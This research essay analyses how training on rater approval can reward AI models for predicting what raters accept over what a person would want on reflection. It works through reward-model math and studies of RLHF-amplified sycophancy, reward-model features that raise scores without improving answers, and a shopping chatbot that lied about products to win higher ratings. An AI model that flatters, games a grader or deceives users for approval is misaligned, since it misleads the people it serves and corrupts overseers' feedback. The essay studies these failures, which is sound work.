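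Knowing what people want is different from having a concept of what they would want on reflection, and it is disputed whether models have a usable concept of the latter. One reason to think they do is that people change in partly predictable ways, so a concept of how someone is likely to change makes her easier to predict. Much of what people write about themselves is also a clumsy attempt to describe what they would want if they were wiser or less afraid. A model would predict such writing better if it had some idea of what they were trying to describe, just as a teacher who knows the correct answer is better at guessing which mistakes a class will make.

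However, people's behavior often departs from the values they profess, and a model can predict both without combining them into a considered view. The combination might also make sense only in familiar situations. Even if the model has a concept of what a person would want on reflection, a developer still has to get it to answer from that concept.

### Both policies simulate a person

If the model does have such a concept, answering from it means predicting a human being. Here Ana's case departs furthest from the vault. The direct translator needs to know how people use words like "diamond" and "pedestal", but it can find the diamond without asking what anyone would conclude. A faithful report on Ana has to work out what a person would conclude, and so does approval prediction. Each can be written as a simulation with four settings:

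- faithful report = Sim(Ana; the relevant facts; time and calm she would trust; "What do you want?")
- approval prediction = Sim(rater; the letters as skimmed; a minute or two; "Is this what Ana would want?")

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed penalizing a reporter whose internal workings help to predict what people will believe. The center objected that a simulator could be scrambled until the penalty no longer detected it. In Ana's case the penalty fails even without scrambling, because it also penalizes a reporter that answers faithfully, perhaps more heavily. A rule of thumb is enough to predict that a rater will accept "keep the income and bring in help", but predicting what Ana would decide after weeks of thought takes a detailed model of her.

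A narrower penalty, on modeling the rater but not Ana, looks more promising when the two are different people. Even then the separation isn't clean, because predicting the rater well includes predicting how he imagines Ana. When Ana scores the answer herself, the penalty can't separate the two policies, because both simulate her and differ only in her information, her state of mind and the question she is answering.

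### Raters who come close

Ana's case is easier in one respect than the vault, where even a patient viewer may find no evidence in the camera footage. The evidence about Ana is in the letters, and a rater can read all forty pages in an afternoon and understand her reasons for leaving. Good raters could therefore come close to a faithful report, and so could a model that predicted their verdicts.

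How closely a model that predicts rater approval matches what a person would want on reflection depends on whether the raters' mistakes are scattered or shared. Suppose seven in ten raters correctly choose "leave" and the other three err in different directions. A model that predicts the most common verdict will answer "leave" every time, which makes it more reliable than a single rater. Now suppose seven in ten wrongly choose "paid care" because it sounds responsible. The same model will answer "paid care" every time, and will be wrong more often than the raters it learned from.

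For questions about the vault, Christiano and colleagues think that labelers who took enough care could perhaps get their error rate down to one in a billion. Nobody could establish such a rate for questions about what a person would want on reflection, because there are no known correct answers to check the labels against. There is also reason to expect raters to make the same errors as each other. *Position* (2026), a paper on which human preferences AI should learn, argues that ratings reflect what feels right given the rater's existing beliefs, even when the rater sincerely wants accuracy. Asking raters what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false only partly helps, because the same beliefs influence their answers. *Position* makes this argument about factual accuracy, where someone can at least look up the facts, whereas a rater who believes that nobody should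 give up a salary at fifty-one has nothing to look up.

Predicting rater approval does no harm on ordinary questions, where it gives the same answer as predicting what the person would want on reflection. On harder questions, it would be safe if the raters had seen all the information the model uses, their mistakes were not biased in one direction, and the model later faced the same kinds of question. The difference between the two predictions matters less when the answer only starts a conversation, because the person can object, than when an assistant acts on the answer while the person is on a plane.

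The policies differ least when Ana scores the answer after she has done the thinking. If she takes a month, learns what she needs to, and then marks "you would leave" as right, her verdict is about as good a record of her reflective preference as anyone could get, provided that reading the answer did not lead her to that verdict. A developer could pay a few patient people to do this for a few questions.

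## Which training setups reward predicting the rater

Few developers could give a person a month to reflect on every training question, so they rely on quicker judgments, some of which will be wrong about what the person would want. How much these errors matter depends on whether a model can learn to predict them.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 questions about what various people would want on reflection. Raters accept the answer the person would actually reach on 900 of them. On the other 100 they accept a different answer, as they do when they accept paid care for Ana. The model earns a point for each accepted answer. A model that faithfully reports what it thinks each person would want, and is always right, scores 900. A model that predicts what the raters will accept, and is right 97% of the time, scores 970.

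If the second model's mistakes are spread evenly across the questions, it loses 27 points on those where the raters are right and gains 97 on the others. It scores higher overall as long as it predicts the raters correctly more than 90% of the time. A real faithful reporter would also misjudge some people, which would usually lower its score further.

A model can beat 900 with far less than 97% accuracy, though. It could answer faithfully except on the kinds of question where it has learned that raters reject the faithful answer. For example, it might learn that raters think it rash to give up a salary for a relative. If it recognizes only 30 of the 100 such questions and answers the rest faithfully, it scores 930. Training can reward learning these patterns one at a time, and the resulting model would still be faithful on most questions.

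Christiano and colleagues make the same argument about the vault, where any systematic error in the labels favors the human simulator. Random errors would not have this effect. If raters rejected one reflective answer in ten at random, the model could not predict which ones, so its best policy would be to give the reflective answer every time and lose the 100 points.

They also say that if training already leans toward the honest reporter, it will still find that reporter when a few labels are wrong. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to teach honest reporting, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. The rate assumed here, one in ten, is a thousand times higher than one in 10,000.

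### How predictable raters are

For any single rater, 97% is too high. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes ten people who chose between pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each person had a usual favorite in every pair and picked it with the same probability in each session, that probability would be about 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect model of these people would then get about one choice in five wrong.

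Noise of this kind reduces the reward for predicting approval but doesn't remove it. If raters accept the reflective answer 40% of the time and their usual alternative 60% of the time on the 100 disputed questions, the reflective answer earns about 40 points on those questions and the alternative about 60. On the remaining questions, the noise lowers both policies' scores equally.

Several studies from 2026 tried to predict individual raters' judgments. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi et al., 2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. The researchers then showed a language model one to eight of a person's earlier judgments and asked it to predict that person's new ones. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Models that saw no examples from the person averaged 45.2% on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness.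 The paper's recommended setup, which uses eight examples and the person's spoken explanations, reached 58.1% and 55.8%. Accuracy hardly improved after four examples.

Some of the gain came from knowledge of the individual annotator. On roughly a fifth of the items, the annotator disagreed with the majority, so predicting the majority label would have been wrong. The models still matched the annotator's label on about 36% of these. But overall they did not reliably beat always guessing each annotator's most common label. Annotators who often chose "neutral" or often disagreed with everyone else were the hardest to predict.

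Training on more of a person's judgments also teaches a model that person's taste. *TIGER* (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five raters of research ideas, two PhD researchers and three language models. For every rater, the reward model trained on that rater's own scores ordered pairs of ideas correctly more often than the reward models trained on the others' scores. Raters have individual habits even in simple labeling. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. One chose "neutral" more often than the rest, and another chose "contradiction" more often.

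Results are weaker for personalized answers, which are closer to Ana's case. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that small reward models trained on people's ratings of such answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ordering. Much stronger models, used directly as judges, did about as well. The human annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

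None of these studies asked raters whether a claim about someone's reflective preference was acceptable, but they suggest that the answers would be partly predictable, especially where raters share an opinion. When a developer pools ratings from many people, a model can predict approval from those shared opinions alone, without knowing who will score a particular answer.

### Five setups

Developers can train on questions like Ana's in at least four ways, or leave them out of training. The last column of the table applies to questions where the two policies give different answers.

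| Setup | What earns the score | Who scores | Which policy earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Giving high probability to an answer that someone wrote | The writer, by example | Predicting the writer, including the wording |
| Pairwise ratings | Beating another answer | Paid raters, then a reward model | Predicting the reward model |
| Model judge | Fitting an instruction about what the person would endorse | Another language model | Predicting the judge |
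| The person's own rating | Pleasing the person now | The target person | Predicting the reaction |
| No training on such questions | Nothing | Nobody | Neither |

### Copying written answers

Imitation training usually minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer a person wrote. Predicting anything about that text more accurately lowers the loss, including things that have nothing to do with Ana.

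If there are eight equally good ways to write that Ana would leave her job, a model that has learned the answer but not the writer's habits gives each version a probability of 1/8, for a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. A model that has also learned that this writer likes short, blunt sentences might give the version the writer chose a probability of 1/2, for a loss of about 0.7, even though both models are right about Ana. Christiano and colleagues conclude that any arbitrariness in human answers works like a labeling error and favors the human simulator.

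A model can learn how someone writes without changing what it reports. It could work out what Ana would want and then phrase the answer as the writer would. But it would need to predict the writer well, and on questions where the writer is mistaken about Ana, using those predictions to choose the content as well would lower the loss further.

Their first suggestion is to train on approval instead of imitation. A person compares the model's answer with an alternative, and the answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise. All eight versions of "she would leave" would get 0, and so would the claim itself if the raters only leaned toward paid care. Raters who felt certain that leaving was rash would still penalize the claim, so the method helps only to the extent that raters are rarely both certain and wrong.

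### Choosing between two answers

With pairwise ratings, a reward model learns a score *r*(*y*) for each answer *y* from raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers *y* to *y′*:

P(*y* ≻ *y′*) = exp(*r*(*y*)) / [exp(*r*(*y*)) + exp(*r*(*y′*))].

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean each answer wins half the time, a gap of 0.5 means the higher-scoring answer wins 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 means it wins 88% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting the scores to raise the probability of the choices raters made. If 62 out of 100 raters choose "paid care" over "she would leave", the fitted gap is ln(62/38), or about 0.5 in favor of paid care.

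Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use this formula to train a language model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The training signal for an answer is the reward model's predicted chance that it beats another answer, minus one half. They updated both models as the choices came in and asked about the pairs of answers where the reward model was least certain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the results of ordinary training on 200,000.

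That study simulated its raters with a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator made every choice according to the Bradley-Terry formula and also judged the final answers. The study therefore measures how quickly a model can learn to satisfy one fairly consistent rater, and a person who changes her mind within three days would be harder to satisfy.

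Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when raters' choices produce a reward gap between answers that agree with a user's false belief and answers that correct it. For Ana, the two groups would be answers in favor of paid care and answers in favor of leaving. Only comparisons between the groups can create a gap. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, the group favored by the average log odds across those comparisons gets the higher average reward.

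Answers in favor of one option can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average score, if raters reject one of them almost unanimously. Suppose raters see ten pairs. In nine of them, 60% choose paid care. In the tenth, only 1% do, because that version moves Ana's father two hundred miles away. Paid care wins 54% of the votes overall, but its average log odds are slightly below zero, so the reward model gives a higher average score to answers in favor of leaving.

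Reward models also respond to features that have little to do with whether an answer is right. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to describe in plain language why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested the descriptions by editing the answers, adding the described feature to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, they identified six features that could raise the score without improving the answer:

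- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- restating details that the user provided
- covering related topics nobody asked about
- decisive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

An answer to Ana could use several of these. For example, "You have told me about your father, your savings and the months with your mother, and you should arrange paid care" repeats her details and sounds confident, but gives no reason to think she would agree.

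The descriptions correctly identified the answer the reward model had scored higher 82% to 92% of the time. The explainer wrote them after seeing which answer won, so a few plain phrases can account for a reward model's choice after the fact, but the result doesn't measure how well they would predict the next one. On the hardest cases in RM-Bench, a test cited in *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models choose the better answer about as often as chance. Those cases control for style. A model trained against such a scorer can earn points without knowing much about Ana or what people think of her.

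### How optimization widens the gap

Developers usually limit how far a model may move in pursuit of reward. They subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If π₀ is the starting model's distribution over answers and β is the weight on the penalty, the best possible result of training is

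π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A small β means a weak penalty and strong optimization. (Shapira and colleagues use the same formula but write β for the inverse quantity.)

Suppose a model starts by giving Ana's faithful answer 80% of the time and the approved answer 20% of the time, and the approved answer earns 0.5 more reward. With β = 0.1, the odds in favor of the approved answer rise by a factor of exp(0.5/0.1) = exp(5), or about 148, from 0.25 to about 37. The model then gives the approved answer about 97% of the time.

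| β | Odds multiplied by | Approved answer's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 0.5 corresponds to 62% of raters preferring paid care. Most people would hesitate over a split like that, but the trained model can become nearly certain of the majority's answer. Someone who later asks it about Ana would see no sign that almost four in ten raters disagreed.

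If there is no reward gap, the factor is 1 and the shares stay at 80% and 20% however strong the optimization is. If raters preferred the faithful answer by the same margin of 0.5, training with β = 0.1 would reduce the approved answer's share to less than 0.2%. The starting point also matters when there is a gap. A model that begins by giving the approved answer once in a thousand times ends up giving it about 13% of the time, instead of 97%. Shapira and colleagues point out more generally that the change is small when the starting model is already confident.

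Their experiments used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 128 responses, half agreeing with the user and half correcting the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses got the higher average reward. They then drew several answers from a model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As they drew more answers, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the questions where the reward favored it and fell on the others.

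So the reward gap predicted the direction of change, as the formula implies. The formula applies to rewards of any kind, but the 30–40% figure comes from questions with a known right answer, and nobody has measured how often reward models favor the wrong answer about a reflective preference. The formula also assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training falls short of this, which may weaken the effect or change it in other ways.

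### A model as the judge

Using another model as the judge might not fix the problem, even if it is instructed to choose the answer that Ana would endorse after learning the facts and thinking them over. Unlike a hurried worker, the judge would read all forty pages every time, but the score would still record only the judge's estimate of what Ana would endorse. If the judge learned what a sensible person endorses from human ratings, that estimate might itself be a prediction of approval, and the model in training would then learn to predict it.

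A judge can reward behavior that its written instructions discourage. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to rank answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They also scored the answers on 89 behaviors and estimated how much weight each behavior carried in the rankings. Sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma 3 12B's rankings, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. Its weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

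The same text therefore produced three different incentives. The judges are fairly small models, and a stronger one might follow the instruction more closely. But one of the three rewarded flattery even though "do not flatter the user" is a much clearer instruction than "choose what she would endorse on reflection".

Model judges also have biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined whether reward models favor or penalize the writing style of particular language models. On average, style sensitivity accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers, but for individual models the figure was 4–16%. A developer who trains a model against a judge that favors its style would see somewhat inflated scores for reasons unrelated to Ana.

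A model judge's errors may also be easier to learn than people's, because a single judge will apply the same view, such as that carers should never give up a salary, to every family it assesses. In *TIGER*, each language-model rater's preferences were distinct enough for a reward model to learn. Model judges are also cheap to run, so a developer can have one score far more answers than people could, which gives the model in training more chances to find what the judge scores highly.

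### When raters also read the reasons

Developers could help a faithful report a great deal by showing raters a justification along with the answer. A hurried reader who missed page 31 of the letters would see the relevant passage if the answer quoted it. In the invented example, quoting the right passages might raise the number of reflective answers that raters accept from 900 to 940, which would shrink the advantage of approval prediction from 70 points to 30.

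But a model that predicts approval can also choose which reasons to give, and the letters contain reasons for several conclusions. For example, Ana checked twice how long her savings would last. An honest justification might use this to show that she was seriously considering leaving, while a justification for paid care could use it to show that she was worried about money. A rater who has not read the rest of the letters would find either one convincing.

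*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) studied language models that judge answers together with the reasoning behind them. It calls reasoning "a double-edged sword" and recommends building judges that check the reasoning instead of being persuaded by it. It adds that checking every step is usually harder than checking the final answer, so a judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably. The paper used factual questions, but in Ana's case there is no answer to check, and a rater has little to go on besides the justification.

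Strong optimization makes this worse because it favors the few most persuasive answers. Suppose every answer in favor of leaving gets a reward of 0.2. Most paid-care answers get 0, but one in a hundred includes a very moving justification and gets 1.5. The average reward for paid care is only 0.015, so raters favor leaving on average. If paid care again starts with a 20% share, mild optimization with β = 1 reduces it to about 17%. Strong optimization with β = 0.1 raises it above 99.9%, and nearly all of those answers use the moving justification. Shapira and colleagues show in general that rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of change this way.

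Raters can also explain their choices to the developer. In the *PERSONAJUDGE* experiments, annotators watched a replay of their own work and said aloud why they had chosen each answer. These explanations improved predictions more than anything else the researchers collected. Developers have good reason to ask for explanations, for example to find out whether raters choose paid care out of habit, but the same explanations would help a model predict the raters.

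### When Ana rates the answer

If Ana scores the answer herself, the training rewards whatever she will accept at that moment. Paid raters prefer paid care, but Ana has just said that she wants to keep her job and cover the evenings. An approval predictor would therefore switch to her plan, and might tell her that after careful thought she would do what she already intends to do. The faithful report stays the same because the letters still point to leaving.

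Studies of individual raters found that predicting one person is harder than predicting a crowd. But people who ask about their own lives tend to reveal what they hope to hear. A model doesn't need Ana's rating history to predict what she will approve of if her message begins with "I've pretty much decided to do the evenings myself".

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may reward agreement with a user because they find the agreeable answer kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or because they hold the same belief and prefer the answer that matches it. The second reason should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Their untested conjecture is that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do. But with independent raters, the ratings would no longer draw on what Ana knows about herself, which matters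 more for questions about her wishes than for the factual questions that Shapira and colleagues studied.

A rater favors a faithful report of what she would want on reflection whenever that matches what she wants now. When the two differ, she might still favor the report if it puts into words something she had half noticed. She rates it lower when the answer is true but unwelcome. Asking her again months later would change which answers are rewarded.

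### When nobody trains on the question

If a developer never includes questions about reflective preferences in training, the model's answer about Ana comes entirely from what it learned on other tasks. There is no reward gap on such questions, so in the formula the answer depends only on the starting tendency.

A model trained on thousands of questions about jobs, money and family has been rewarded for answers that raters liked. It might tell Ana to keep the income and bring in help because that kind of advice was rewarded before, even though no rater has ever seen a question about what someone would want on reflection. Training may also strengthen a more general habit of working out what a grader rewards.

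Gaebler and colleagues found that rewarded habits can carry over to new subjects. They altered preference labels to favor gender stereotypes in job recommendations, fitted reward models to those labels, and trained models to produce the answers the reward models scored highest. With ordinary neural reward models, the trained models recommended more stereotypical jobs and also more stereotypical movies, although they hadn't been trained on movies.

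Better habits also carried over. When Gaebler and colleagues penalized sycophancy in feedback on poems and mathematical solutions, the models became less swayed by the user's opinion in feedback on written arguments, which the training had left out. In both cases the new task closely resembled the old one. A question about what Ana would conclude after months of thought is less like anything the raters scored, and it is unclear which habit the model would apply to it.

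## How far approval departs from what people later endorse

When raters would approve an answer that differs from what the person would conclude on reflection, training rewards the model for predicting the raters' approval. It therefore matters how often the two differ and by how much. Nobody has the person's considered answer, so researchers compare approval with something they can observe, such as a second rating given after the person has learned how things turned out. These substitutes capture only part of what reflection would involve.

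### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people rate a shopping chatbot twice. Participants saw a list of products and a requirement set by the researchers, such as 8K resolution for a television. Only the chatbot had information on which products met it. Participants asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy something, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

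The 200 participants each used one of two chatbots, both built on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The researchers had trained one on judgments made right after a conversation and the other on judgments made after a simulated outcome. In both cases, a larger language model played the customer and supplied the judgments. The paper's title abbreviates the name of the second method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

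| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The value of a decision is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

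Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot claims that one does, and the customer is 90% sure of it, she expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. With an honest chatbot, she would buy nothing and get 0. She would therefore rate the lying chatbot higher, although buying the television would give her −1. In the simulated training runs, satisfaction rose while the value of customers' decisions fell.

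The researchers used hindsight about a purchase as a stand-in for reflection, but hindsight covers only the part that involves learning the facts. They had fixed what the customer wanted, so nobody could think it over and realize that she didn't care about 8K. That kind of change in preferences is most of what matters for Ana.

Hindsight can also differ from reflection because it is affected by luck. If Ana quit her job and her father died six weeks later, she might wish she had taken unpaid leave, but careful thought beforehand might still have led her to quit. She would also never see how the other choice would have gone. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing got no further information either.

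### Regret in real conversations

Sharma and McCain (both at Anthropic) and colleagues looked for regret among people using Claude for their own purposes in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). The paper is about disempowerment, which it defines as the extent to which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't match their values. Chat transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, as when a user asks the chatbot to decide who is right in a quarrel or sends a message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

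They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Ana's question would fall under relationships and lifestyle.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. The share was well below average when the transcript showed, often through a user's stated regret, that she had acted against her values or adopted a judgment that wasn't hers. In one group of conversations, users had sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude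 drafted, and then complained that the words weren't their own.

This is weaker evidence than the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 in the shopping study, though the pattern looks similar. The shoppers rated the same conversation twice, whereas Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations by different people. They also identified the second group partly by its expressions of regret, so its low ratings are unsurprising. And each rating covered a whole conversation, which doesn't show how the user would have rated a different answer.

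Voiced regret also misses a lot, because Sharma and colleagues could see it only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. Some users may have regretted a message because it got an angry reply, not because it misrepresented them. The most serious problem is that people may never regret a change in their beliefs that they don't notice. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up than average, and most of those users still held the beliefs. If a chatbot persuaded Ana that she had never really wanted to nurse her father, she might thank it and never complain.

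A reward model need not fully share users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They took 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This reward model therefore did not reproduce the strong preference for such answers found in users' clicks, but it did not select against them either.

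### Training on people's own ratings

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on people's ratings and then had some of the same people try them. The ratings came from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who rated chatbot answers in 2023 for an earlier project, PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B without further training. Two were copies fine-tuned on the 2023 ratings, one on everyone's ratings and the other with an added component that learned each person's tastes. The last was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

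On a 100-point scale, participants rated the individually fine-tuned model 5.8 points above the original and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. The model with the written description scored 3.6 points below the original, partly because its answers were shorter. Individual tuning added only about 1.5 points, so most of the gain came from learning what people in general like.

A language model also scored the chatbots' behavior on 10-point scales. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) by 0.63, and the specificity of answers by 0.46. With the other traits and answer length held constant, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for sycophancy, and 1.1 points higher for relationship-seeking.

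Multiplying these figures gives a rough idea of where the approval came from. The increase in specificity corresponds to about 2.2 rating points, and the increases in sycophancy and relationship-seeking together correspond to about 1.8. People would probably endorse the more specific answers on reflection, but it is less clear that they would endorse the flattery.

Kirk and colleagues didn't ask participants to reconsider their ratings later, so the study shows which traits people reward in the moment, and the idea that they would reject some of them on reflection is an inference. Participants did reread what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although the share who used chatbots every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. But someone can keep the same general wishes for two years and still like a flattering answer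 that conflicts with those wishes.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with simulated users, giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and having it play that person. The simulated users put the four models in the same overall order as the real participants, but their messages were more sycophantic. They averaged 3.41 out of 10 for sycophancy, compared with 1.18 for real people, who almost never flattered the chatbot, so a simulated Ana would probably accept a claim about her wishes too readily.

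Simulated users were also poor at predicting individuals. They picked the participant's favorite of the four models 32.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Showing GPT-4o the participant's conversations raised this to 40.1%. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations gave the same favorite 68.8% of the time. Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulation methods may do better. A developer who trained on the simulated ratings would still have to account for two gaps, one between simulated and real approval and another between real approval and what people would want on reflection.

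### Predicting which life people would choose

A newer model did much better on questions closer to Ana's. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. One story follows a folk musician who tours with her brothers, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They also gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and told it to answer as an adult American. They did this before publishing the human results, so the model could not have learned the answers from them.

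Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time. The reported correlations imply that GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice more often, about 66% of the time, or 68% when it could reason first.

This is partly because people's choices are noisy. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that respondents answered as if at random about 30% of the time, and that on average 20% of people truly preferred the less popular life in a pair. On these estimates, a predictor that always named the more popular life would match about 71% of choices. One that always named each person's true preference would match about 85%, since it would match half of the random answers.

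GPT-5.4 came close to the first figure but not the second. Giving it the person's age, gender, marital status and number of children didn't meaningfully help, nor did adding their answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like work, money and risk. Abdel Haq and colleagues write that they can't establish the preferences of specific individuals. If Ana were among the one in five who prefer the less popular life, a model that followed the majority would be wrong about her no matter how well it did overall.

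This study uses a stated choice, which typically took about two minutes, as a stand-in for reflection. That is longer than a click on a chat answer, but the researchers gave people no chance to learn more, reconsider or discuss the choice. The life that most people choose is probably also the one most raters would accept as sensible for someone else. A model that predicted approval could therefore do about as well as one designed to infer what people want.

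When GPT-5.4 reasoned before choosing, its choices placed more than twice as much value on extra years of life, relative to income, as people's choices did. Without reasoning, the model's choices placed about 45% more value on them than people's did. People who thought for a month might also decide that the extra years were worth more, in which case the model's answer would be closer to what they would want on reflection. Or the model might have been wrong. The study can't show which is true because it compares the model only with people's quick choices. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet be certain whether models recover life preferences or reproduce systematic biases that look like preferences.

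### Families deciding for patients

Hospitals regularly ask people to do what Ana's question requires of a model. When a patient can't make decisions, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, often a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question (what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if able) and a moral claim (that the right choice is to follow that decision). A faithful report about Ana answers a similar factual question.

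To measure how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, researchers describe imaginary medical situations to patients who can still decide, ask what they would want, and ask each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. More than 90% of the situations involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive, such as restarting the heart of someone in a coma. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the review found 79% accuracy for patients' current health and 58% for situations involving dementia.

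Patients answered separately from their surrogates, so surrogates could not score better by giving an answer the patient would find pleasant or reassuring. In this respect, the patient's own answer is a better standard for judging a prediction than a rating of that prediction.

High accuracy can still reflect very little knowledge of the person. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, surrogates agreed with patients 96% of the time about whether to accept a clot-dissolving drug. Almost everyone wanted it. Only 5 of the 200 patients would have refused, and surrogates identified just one of them. A common way to correct for this is Cohen's kappa,

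κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

In this case chance alone would give about 95% agreement, so kappa was only 0.18. For a question about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. Raw accuracy would also make approval prediction look good, because most people agree on the easy questions.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried replacing the surrogate with a rule that used no personal information. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the situations where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. The researchers suspect that these situations were easier to predict than the rest.

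The evidence is mixed on whether relatives predict a patient's wishes better after discussing them with the patient. The 2006 review found no improvement. A table in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes one small study in which earlier discussion was associated with markedly higher accuracy, and another in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which discussion only made surrogates less likely to answer that they didn't know. If that is typical, discussion makes relatives more confident but not more accurate.

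Surrogates may also choose what they themselves would want in the patient's place. Shalowitz and colleagues, however, wrote that they did not know why surrogates are so often wrong. There is more direct evidence that surrogates decide by what would be good for the patient instead of what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Similarly, Ana's raters may accept paid care because they believe it is best for her, without asking whether she would want it.

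The patient's own answer is an imperfect stand-in too. Patients well enough to answer have to imagine being in a coma or having dementia, and Shalowitz and colleagues point out that nobody can find out what patients want once they are incapacitated. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care. A surrogate who correctly predicts a patient's answer today may therefore be wrong about what the patient would choose when the decision has to be made.

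### Software that predicts patients' wishes

The rule that matched surrogates' accuracy led to proposals for better predictors. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. It would use large surveys to estimate which treatment a patient would choose, given characteristics such as age, religion and education. A newer proposal is to fine-tune a language model on the patient's own digital records, including their writing, so that it can answer as the patient would.

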